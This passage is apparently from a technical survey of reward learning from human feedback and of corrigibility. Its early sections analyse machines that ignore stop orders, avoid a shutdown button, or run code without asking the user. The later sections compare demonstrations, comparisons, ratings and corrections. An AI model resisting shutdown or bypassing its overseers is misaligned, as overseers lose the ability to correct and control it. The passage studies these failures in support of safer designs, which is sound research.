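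Defenders reply that if a machine considers the true reward from the start and learns correctly, it will end up resisting only mistaken attempts to stop it. If it leaves out the true reward, they say, the fault lies in its initial assumptions, not in its learning. This is right, but people want an off switch largely because those assumptions may be wrong. Defenders also say that some uncertainty will always remain because no real machine will learn everything. The table suggests that a little uncertainty gives little protection, because a machine that is 99 per cent sure should ignore anyone who errs more than about 1 per cent of the time.

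### When the reward model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can make an uncertain machine ignore an order to stop. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In one example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10 per cent of machines, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. A faulty machine is uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both values are higher than the safe action's. It therefore takes the risky action whatever the person says, and ignores an order to shut down for the same reason.

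The risky action is really worth −50 for half of the faulty machines, or 5 per cent of all machines, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. If the designers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any machine that starts the risky one. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

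Hard-coding obedience to a shutdown button is not enough if a faulty machine can avoid the place where people can press it. Carey considers rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even sound machines shut down, so they do nothing useful. Another option is to give the machine exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected, which is meant to make it indifferent to shutdown. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the button has a small downside for the machine, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, such as spare parts from the button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists indifference as one of three approaches to shutdown, along with uncertainty and designing agents to behave as if shutdown will never happen.

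Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a machine with no reason to remove it. People would then rely on one simple component, and an error in the reward model would not disable it.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a case for some disobedience. It studies a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. The paper proves that if the robot's model is correct, inferring what the person wants does at least as well on average as following every order. If the person sometimes errs, inference eventually does better, because the robot can disregard the mistaken orders.

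But in simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that was missing some relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Suppose a robot counts only steps and can take routes of 4, 6 or 8 steps. A resident who wanted a short route would order 4, and one who wanted a long route would order 8. A resident who orders the 6-step route because it avoids a sleeping baby will therefore seem to the robot to be making a mistake. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still learned to do well in the end. The researchers therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

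They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its reward estimate, based on a single order, would have led it to do what the person asked. If this happens too rarely, its features are probably inadequate and it should keep obeying. In simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

Carey objects that some errors would also make the test unreliable. Suppose the robot's software treats two actions as the same. Whenever the person orders the better action, the robot records a correct prediction. It therefore passes the test, but afterwards it always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot could pass perfectly and then never shut down.

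### People and machines that see different things

The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot may have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its goals.

In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

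| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to allow the code on the new system and refuse it on the old one, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. The assistant does best by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The gain comes entirely from running old code on the old system, which the user would have refused if asked.

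Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the system, when the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. When the user knows the full number, the assistant asks about only one of the two types of code, and the average value rises from 1 to 1.33. Limited communication can also reduce deference, but if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always defer without losing any value.

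These examples assume that the assistant's goals are correct, so bypassing the user is in the user's interest. An observer could not easily tell such an assistant from one that bypasses people because its reward is wrong. This is a reason to make machines report the information they have before they request permission, and to accept some loss of value when they cannot report it. The results cover a single decision and assume that asking has no downside.

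### A command first, then evidence

It is probably best for the machine to obey a stop command at once, without first working out whether the person is right, and for the learner to use the command as evidence about the reward afterwards. Treating the command only as evidence fails when the machine is overconfident or its reward model is wrong, which is when people most need the off switch. But if the learner ignores the evidence, the machine may make the same mistake as soon as someone turns it back on.

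Obeying every stop can lower a robot's average payoff, because people sometimes stop good actions. In the earlier example, if the robot is 95 per cent sure and its confidence is justified, it gets 3.395 on average by deferring to someone who errs in 10 per cent of cases and 3.55 by acting at once, so deferring loses 0.155. But if the true probability is only 60 per cent, deferring gets 1.96 and acting at once gets 0.4, so deferring gains 1.56. Always obeying is therefore better on average if more than about 9 per cent of such robots are overconfident to this degree. With possible losses as large as those in Carey's example, a much smaller percentage would be enough.

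The example of the toddler in the car is a good reason to limit who can use the switch. Designers can set those limits in advance, so the machine does not have to judge each press by whether it agrees with it.

A machine that must obey a stop command may still try to keep the command from being given, like the agent that avoided its user so it could keep collecting rocks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in every setting of a broad class. It proposes using several separate rewards in strict order of priority instead. The machine considers the task only after it has satisfied the requirements about shutdown and tampering, so if people specify those requirements correctly, no amount of task reward can justify disabling the switch.

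A stop can also mislead the learner about the reward. In the muddy hallway, under the two-option model, a single press counted as evidence of a rug penalty above 47, when the true penalty was 15. People also switch robots off to charge them, clean them or test the button, and they may do so more freely if the robot always obeys. A learner that treats these stops as objections will learn that ordinary, useful behaviour is bad, so it helps to record why someone pressed the button.

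## Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and ratings compared in experiments

Designers can rarely collect every kind of feedback, so they want to know which kind produces the best behaviour for a given amount of data. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds in ten simulated environments: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with driving tasks.

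### Six data types in ten environments

The team recorded agents at many stages of training and cut the recordings into 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps for each environment. Software then played the part of the person:

| Data type | What the simulated person provided |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the segment's total reward |
| Comparison | Which of two segments had the higher total reward |
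| Demonstration | A segment performed by a well-trained agent |
| Correction | A better segment by a well-trained agent, from the same starting point as a weaker one |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive comparison | Which of two such groups had the higher reward |

The researchers trained a reward model on each type of feedback and then a new agent on each reward model. The two descriptive types generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations produced the best ones in Swimmer. Other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. In three environments, some types produced agents as good as the well-trained ones, but in Swimmer and Ant the learned rewards worked much worse than the true reward.

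Descriptions probably succeeded in large part because of the simulation. The learner received 10,000 of them, each giving the true average reward for one small group of situations. A rating contains far less information because it reduces up to 50 steps to one of ten scores. To provide descriptions, a resident would have to put a number on rolling forward with muddy wheels halfway across the rug, and then on thousands of other situations. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from real people.

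With less data, ratings and descriptions became noticeably less useful, while comparisons were less affected. The test may have been unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the team derived the rating scale and the groups from the full dataset before removing most of it.

The team also added noise to the rewards behind the feedback. Descriptions were the most robust. Rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their accuracy, while those learned from demonstrations were initially less accurate and changed less. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agents, especially with corrections. The team hypothesizes that noise mostly reverses choices between nearly equal segments, which keeps the reward model from exaggerating tiny differences.

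A reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how well an agent performed. In Humanoid, agents did almost as well as the experts even though the learned rewards, particularly those from demonstrations, correlated weakly with the true reward. In Ant, agents did badly despite a high correlation. Tien and colleagues had found the same mismatch between accuracy and performance with comparisons, so ranking data types by reward-model accuracy may lead to choosing the wrong one.

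The team also combined all six types by averaging their reward models' scores. In HalfCheetah, the average did as well as the best single type, but in Walker2d it did no better than a typical one. An early trial in HalfCheetah suggests that the choice of types matters, because every pair that left out corrections, the weakest type there, did better than either of its members alone.

### The same amount of feedback, divided differently

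Averaging separately trained reward models is a crude way to combine them, because their scales differ. Baur and colleagues instead learn one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. They score policies on a scale where 0 is acting at random and 100 is a nearly optimal policy trained on the true reward. On a small grid with a cliff, averaging scored 55 and joint learning scored 100.

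In that test, however, the combined learner also had more data than any single-type learner. On the grids it received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. The team therefore ran a second test with a fixed total of 64 pieces of feedback, or 256 in Lunar Lander, and searched for the best way to divide them:

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Best pair | All four |
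|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.0 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 16.9 | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 15.0 | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Grid with traps | 74.5 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 41.7 | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 101.4 (demonstrations and ratings) | 112.4 |

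Two other environments, Acrobot and CartPole, were too easy to separate the types, as nearly everything scored between 97 and 100.

On the grids, all four types of feedback together scored between 95 and 100 with the larger dataset. With only 64 pieces of feedback, they scored between 46 and 62, and comparisons alone did better on two of the three grids. Much of the earlier advantage therefore came from having more feedback. Combining some pairs of types did help, though. On the cliff grid, demonstrations and ratings together scored 99, while neither scored above 62 alone.

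Maps of the learned rewards suggest why. After demonstrations, the learner's reward estimates were certain along the demonstrated path and uncertain in most other places. Ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about the area around it. Comparisons gave information about more places but sometimes led the learner to overvalue those that agents merely pass through often. Stops mainly identified places to avoid.

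These figures need some caution. Most of the grid scores have standard errors of 5 to 12 points, and the best pair is the highest-scoring of six. The search also judged each division by how well the trained policy performed, which designers can measure precisely only in a simulation. A demonstration counts as one piece of feedback in the budget, the same as pressing a stop button, although the team capped the number of demonstrations.

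Baur and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards still worked after the environment changed. They kept each reward fixed and trained new policies on grids where moves went wrong more often, in an Acrobot with arms of unequal length, and in a Lunar Lander with wind and stronger gravity. On the grids and in Acrobot, performance fell more slowly with all four types of feedback combined than with any single type or direct imitation. This makes sense for the grids, because a robot that slips off a demonstrated path needs reward estimates for the places beside it. In Lunar Lander, rewards learned from demonstrations alone were also robust.

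### When the learner trusts people too much

The next test gave the learner a false description of one data type at a time. For example, the simulated person answered comparisons almost at random, with a β of 0.01, while the learner assumed a β of 5. These are the scores on the cliff grid, using the larger dataset:

| Type the learner was wrong about | That type alone, described correctly | That type alone, described wrongly | All four types, with this one described wrongly |
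|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 | 47 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 | 15 | 38 |
| Ratings | 41 | 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 84 | 29 | 100 |

When all four descriptions were wrong, the score was 43. The other data types made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for a bad demonstration, even though only one of the 385 pieces of feedback was a demonstration. The learner treats every step of a demonstration as a separate choice. It assumed a β of 10 when the true value was 0.1, so it interpreted nearly random steps as deliberate ones.

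Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, explain why overestimating people's rationality level, β, does more harm than underestimating it. If people never make mistakes, the true reward is among those that fit their choices best, whatever β the learner assumes, so a low β only makes the learner less confident. But if people make a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

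In the example with two hypotheses about the muddy rug, a resident who minds the mud might still cross the rug once by mistake. A learner that assumes a β of 1 would then lower its belief that the resident minds from 0.5 to 0.27, and one that assumes a β of 3 would lower it to 0.05.

Designers can estimate β by giving people a known goal and seeing how often they choose badly. Ghosal and colleagues tried this with simulated people in small grid worlds, using 20 pieces of feedback to estimate β and then five to learn an unknown reward. The estimate worked almost as well as the true β, and much better than the usual default of 1 when the simulated people were very erratic. Estimating β also helped in a study with real people, and when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann formula does not describe.

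Skalse and Abate proved that with unlimited data of one type, a wrong β merely rescales the reward. Here the learner had only five pieces of feedback, so a wrong β could mislead it badly.

The true β also changes which data type is most informative. Even when both types had the same β, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons if people were reliable, but less informative if people were very unreliable. This is probably because a comparison can involve a much larger difference in reward than a single step of a demonstration. With a β of 0.1, someone picks the better of two steps that differ by 1 point only 52 per cent of the time, but picks the better of two trajectories that differ by 30 points 95 per cent of the time.

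### What changes with real people

Simulated people make only the errors that a programmer gives them. They don't struggle with a joystick, get bored or press the wrong button, and demonstrations take them no more effort than clicks. Metz and colleagues note that the noise they simulated may understate human error, because it mostly affects close decisions and leaves out misclicks and misunderstandings.

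In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), fifteen people taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used two methods. One learned from five demonstrations, which people gave by steering the arm with a keyboard, and the other learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The team chose these amounts so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with both methods.

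With real teachers, the methods were no longer equal. Participants thought that the robot trained partly on comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that method for future use (p < 0.05 for both). Many had trouble steering the arm, and the demonstrations often led the learner to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. When the obstacle was closer in a test, the arm sometimes did not move toward the goal as a result. But participants did not find the method with comparisons significantly easier. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and some pairs of movements were hard to tell apart.

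*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used a standard workload questionnaire to compare the effort of answering comparisons with that of giving demonstrations by moving a robot's arm, with 12 people in each group. The physical demand scores were 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. The overall workload scores were 17.4 and 24.2, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.205), and without the physical part they were 20.1 and 22.7. Comparisons clearly took less physical effort, but there is little evidence that they were less mentally tiring.

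*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a questionnaire to ask people whether ratings or comparisons were more mentally demanding and which let them do the task better. Such answers measure how the work felt, which may differ from how accurate it was.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the data type. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), two groups of 20 people watched the same robot demonstrations in the same order. One group gave scores from 0 to 100, and the other estimated how much of the task the robot had completed. The progress estimates contained information that the scores did not, although both were numbers. Showing everyone the same behaviour also lets researchers measure how much people agree, which they cannot learn from a simulation.

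### Choosing a question

A learner can get more from each answer by choosing its questions. The usual measure of a good question is its *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. Bıyık and colleagues write it as

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the robot would still be if it knew the true reward, averaged over the rewards it considers possible. A good question is easy for the person to answer, but the robot cannot predict the answer.

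Suppose the robot is equally unsure whether the resident minds mud on the rug, and it can ask one of two questions:

- *Should I pass the rug on the left or the right?* Both routes are clean and equally long, so the answer is a coin toss whether or not the resident minds mud. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.
- *Should I cross the rug or go round it?* The robot is just as unsure of the answer. But with a β of 1, the resident gives the answer that fits their preference 73 per cent of the time, which leaves an entropy of 0.84 bits. The gain is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits. With a β of 3, it would be 0.72 bits.

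An older method, *volume removal*, looks for questions whose answers the robot cannot predict, and it rates these two questions equally. It would even accept a choice between two identical recordings. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has learned only that its owner's preferred merging speed is between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would divide the range in half, but no human could answer reliably.

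In simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. In studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm, participants also found the information-gain questions easier to answer.

The robot can also use this measure to decide when to stop asking questions. If designers set a threshold in bits for each question, the robot should stop once no question is worth more than its threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 bits, asking about the rug is worthwhile if the resident's β is 3 but not if it is 1.

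### Whether to start with demonstrations

Bıyık and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations first and comparisons second. A demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, because the robot does not choose what the person demonstrates. Comparisons can be more informative if they come later, because the robot can choose ones that address what the demonstrations left unclear.

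They present this as a theorem, but the argument is fully convincing only when the robot asks a single question. For several questions, the argument would require the robot to plan the best sequence, but their method picks questions one at a time.

In their simulations, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons taught the robot as much as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. But on the robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to give, the robot learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, because the poor ones led it to assign a high probability to the wrong reward.

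Ghosal and colleagues object to starting with demonstrations as a general rule, because comparisons can be more informative when people are unreliable. Their objection is about which type of data to ask for next, so it is compatible with the theorem, which is about the best order for someone who will collect both types anyway. A robot that overestimates people's skill will also ask for demonstrations when it should ask for comparisons.

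### Choosing the format as well

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the robot choose both where to ask and what format to use. Their robots learn to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. A robot first groups similar situations and asks more about the groups where the latest feedback contradicted its beliefs. It then picks the format with the highest score:

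p / (V · C) + √(log t / n)

Here p is the probability that the person will answer in this format, and C is the burden of answering. V is the mismatch that remained between the robot's model and the feedback after the robot last learned from this format, so a smaller V is better. The last term is a bonus for formats the robot has rarely tried, where t is the current round number and n is the number of times the robot has received feedback in this format.

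Suppose a person answers 90 per cent of requests to approve or reject an action, at a cost of 1 each, and 50 per cent of requests for a correction, at a cost of 3 each. If V is 0.6 for approval and 0.1 for corrections, then before the bonus, approval scores 0.9 / (1 × 0.6) = 1.5 and corrections score 0.5 / (3 × 0.1) = 1.67. The robot asks for a correction, although it has a higher cost and the person is less likely to give one.

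Corrections worked best of the single formats, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. Approval took many more answers to reach the same result, and it worked considerably better when combined with corrections. The best order depended on the task. The robot learned to push a box faster when demonstrations came before corrections, but demonstrations worked better after corrections when it had to avoid vases. Choosing the format adaptively worked about as well as the alternatives or better in all four test environments.

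The method assumes that the effort each format takes and people's likelihood of responding are known in advance, and that their feedback is always accurate. If the feedback is less reliable, a format could look better than it is, because V measures agreement with the feedback and not with the truth.

### Asking about what the demonstrations neglected

People who demonstrate a task cannot attend to everything at once. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright and away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. If the reward function is learned as though the demonstration showed everything the person cares about, it will give no weight to distance from people, and the robot's first questions will be used to correct that error.

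Merker and colleagues first diagnose which features the demonstrations covered well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-covered features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have little or no effect on the reward. Its uncertainty is then mostly about the neglected features, so it asks about those when it chooses questions by information gain. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

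In simulation, discarding the misleading conclusions improved the results by an average of 13 per cent after five questions and 11 per cent after ten. In a user study, 12 people answered questions about a simulated arm carrying coffee, with and without each part of the method. After ten questions, the corrected starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload that participants reported.

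One drawback of explanations is that if people consider only their distance from the cup, their answers cannot show how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Some participants also disliked having to focus on a single feature, and the group did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations.

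The study gave the method favourable conditions. The researchers told participants what the robot should take into account and gave the robot a correct diagnosis of what it had missed. A wrong diagnosis would make the robot discard something it had learned correctly.

### Different information and different errors

Metz and colleagues suggest two reasons for combining data types. One type may contain information that another lacks, or it may correct the other's errors. The first reason would apply even if people never made mistakes, while the second depends on the types having different errors.

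The equal-budget test by Baur and colleagues is good evidence for the first reason, because the learner had a correct model of the simulated people and no extra data. Demonstrations and ratings together did far better than either alone on two of the grids. But the benefit depended on which types were paired and on the environment, and including all four types often wasted part of the budget. The gains that Anand and Saisubramanian found from mixing formats also support the first reason, although their learner introduces some errors of its own. When a person picks the safer of two safe actions, the learner marks the other as unacceptable.

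The evidence for the second reason is weaker. In the misdescription test, the combined learner had much more data than the single-type learners, and in most cases only one of its four sources was faulty. Real people often make the same error across several types of feedback. A resident who watches the robot through a grainy camera will miss the same mud when rating a trip, comparing two trips or deciding whether to press stop.

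The best evidence from real people is the study in which 15 comparisons and one demonstration beat five demonstrations. A simulated teacher would have done equally well with both, which suggests that the comparisons made up for people's clumsy steering. The study had no group that gave only comparisons, so it is unclear whether the one demonstration helped.

Combining types of feedback can also worsen results if the learner trusts the wrong type. On the cliff grid, the learner scored 92 using only comparisons and ratings. Adding stops and a single misdescribed demonstration lowered the score to 38.
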